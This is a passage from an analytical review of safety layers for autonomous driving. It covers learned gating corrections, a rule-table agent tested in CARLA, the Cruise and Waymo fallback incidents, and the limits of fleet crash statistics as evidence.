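| Total unsafe scenarios | 244 | 140 | 726 |

The reported 48% reduction counts only the repaired scenarios. The net reduction is 43% after including the 13 scenarios that became unsafe. Retraining the whole network did far more harm than good, but the comparison puts retraining at a disadvantage because it used only scenarios in which the original policy had failed. Adding ordinary driving to the training data might have preserved more of the network's existing abilities.

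None of the 13 new failures could have occurred if the safety theorem's conditions had held. Under the theorem, the car stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in a feasible or recoverable state. The proof assumes that the software can identify exactly which states are feasible and which are recoverable, and that the current state and action fully determine the next state.

The program uses networks to estimate the sets. It labels a state as feasible if the original policy had no failure during a simulated drive of limited length, so it misses crashes that would happen just after the drive ends. The gate opens when the estimated feasibility falls below 0.3 and the estimate of G is at least 0.1. It closes when the estimated feasibility exceeds 0.9. A closed gate therefore leaves the original policy in control even when the feasibility estimate is only 0.5.

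The threshold for G is also lenient. With the training discount of 0.99, a value of 0.1 could represent either a certain recovery about 230 steps away or a quick recovery that succeeds once in ten attempts.

The gate opened in about 202 of the 244 originally unsafe scenarios. About 85 of those failed despite the correction, and the remaining 42 or so unsafe scenarios never received one. The gate also opened in about 85 originally safe scenarios and caused an incident in 13 of them, or about one in seven.

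These totals don't distinguish failures caused by estimation errors from those in which a crash was already unavoidable. A better network would help with the first kind, but preventing the second would require the policy to avoid entering such states.

### A fixed safety table around learned experts

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a calculated safe distance to limit which actions the networks may take. The four possible actions are to speed up, keep speed, slow down and change lane. At each step, the software checks whether the car is a safe distance from the vehicles ahead and behind in its own lane and the neighbouring one. The four yes-or-no answers select one of 16 rows in a table, and the row lists the permitted actions.

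The agent consists of up to 11 networks. One can choose from all four actions, four can choose from three, and six can choose from two. If the table forbids the first network's choice, the software switches to the network that lacks that action and then, if necessary, to the one that lacks both rejected actions. Each network therefore learns to choose well from a restricted list.

Yan and colleagues trained the agent in CARLA. It received the exact state of every vehicle from the simulator and drove at no more than 10 m/s (36 km/h), which is slow for a motorway. In the adversarial tests, nearby cars could suddenly force their way into its lane. The table shows the share of test episodes without a collision. It also covers a simpler agent that tries its actions in order of estimated value until one passes a safety check.

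| Test | Full system | Simpler check | No safety check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 100% | 100% | 8.6% |
| Joining the motorway | 100% | 100% | 97.3% |
| Leaving the motorway | 100% | 99.7% | 62.1% |
| Two lanes, adversarial | 92.9% | 38.0% | 5.0% |
| Joining, adversarial | 95.4% | 89.7% | 62.0% |
| Leaving, adversarial | 92.7% | 66.6% | 27.5% |

On a road with more than two lanes, the full system had no collisions in normal traffic but collided in 13.4% of adversarial episodes. It took the correct exit in 80.2% of the normal exit tests, compared with 42.3% for the simpler agent.

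In normal traffic, the simpler check was almost as safe as the full system. In the adversarial two-lane test, most of the full system's improvement came from counting a car that straddles the lane marking as being in both lanes, and from related changes. Adding these changes to the simpler agent raised its collision-free rate from 38.0% to 87.5%, and the full system added another 5.4 percentage points.

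Yan and colleagues report no collisions in training, even in the adversarial settings where the trained agent crashed in 5 to 7% of episodes. These results are hard to reconcile, since random exploration should make collisions more likely during training. Each episode lasts at most 40 seconds, so 1,000 episodes without a collision amount to at most about 11 hours of slow driving.

The adversarial crashes are less surprising. The table checks the neighbouring lane mainly to decide whether the agent may move into it. A car that forces its way in from that lane can eliminate the safe distance in a single step, as the cut-ins in earlier sections did.

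### When the fallback is unsafe

If the car is too close to the vehicles both ahead and behind, and the neighbouring lane is closed, the table of Yan and colleagues permits only keeping the present speed, and marks this as safe. But a car doing 10 m/s that is 5 metres behind another doing 5 m/s will hit it in one second if both keep their speeds. The rule ensures that there is always a permitted action, but it labels that action safe without showing that it is.

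A fallback manoeuvre went wrong in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped. According to the suspension order the California Department of Motor Vehicles issued three weeks later, the car then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath it. It travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 mph (11 km/h) before stopping again.

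Cruise told the federal road safety regulator in its recall filing that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. Pulling out of traffic is a reasonable response to a minor side impact, but this car was already stationary and the safe action was to stay there. The software chose the wrong fallback because its estimate of the situation was wrong, and a filter using the same estimate would have approved the manoeuvre.

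A rule to stop and stay put would have prevented this second movement, but staying stopped can also cause problems. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars stayed stopped while they waited for an answer.

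A stationary car can satisfy almost every collision constraint described so far while blocking an ambulance. The fallback also depended on staff shared by many cars, and there were too few of them when many cars needed help at once. If staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 150 arrive each minute, 500 cars are waiting after ten minutes. Testing one car at a time would not reveal this backlog, because it can form even when each car's software behaves as designed.

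Hively (2026), in *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride*, reports that some passengers have experienced sudden stops and wrong turns, as well as crashes. A passenger cannot tell whether a sudden stop came from a safety layer working correctly, a safety layer reacting to something harmless, or the planner itself.

### What crash statistics can show

In December 2025, after well over 100 million miles without a human driver, Waymo reported that its cars had fewer than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. By August 2026, its total had passed 200 million miles. The crash comparison is strong evidence about the whole system on the roads where it operates, provided the human figures come from comparable roads. None of the simulated results in the earlier sections provides similar evidence.

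A fleet's crash rate is very weak evidence of how well its constraint layer works, because different combinations of planner and layer can produce the same rate. If a planner alone would cause one serious crash per million miles and the layer prevents nine in ten, the fleet has one per ten million miles. A planner ten times safer would produce the same rate with a layer that does nothing. The rate also depends on the sensors, the maps, the choice of roads and the reactions of other drivers.

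Crash rates also provide little information about very rare failures. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet that had driven 5 million miles would have had a 61% to 95% chance of never encountering the fault. Over 200 million miles, the fault would appear 2 to 20 times on average, so Waymo's mileage is enough to expose errors of this kind.

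Showing that a fleet reduces deaths takes still more driving. NVIDIA says safety is hard to evaluate because the targets, most of which are based on human driving, are strict. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Waymo also keeps revising its software, and the newest version has driven only a fraction of the company's total miles.

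Crash counts leave out some harms, such as when a robotaxi blocks a junction for half an hour or a safety layer brakes hard for a plastic bag.

An outsider would need to know how many plans the layer rejects per million miles, how many of those would have led to a crash, and what happened after each rejection to judge how well it works. Waymo could estimate how many crashes the rejected plans would have caused by replaying them in its simulator with the layer switched off. The estimate would depend on how realistically the simulated drivers react, but it would measure the layer's effect directly, unlike the whole fleet's crash rate.
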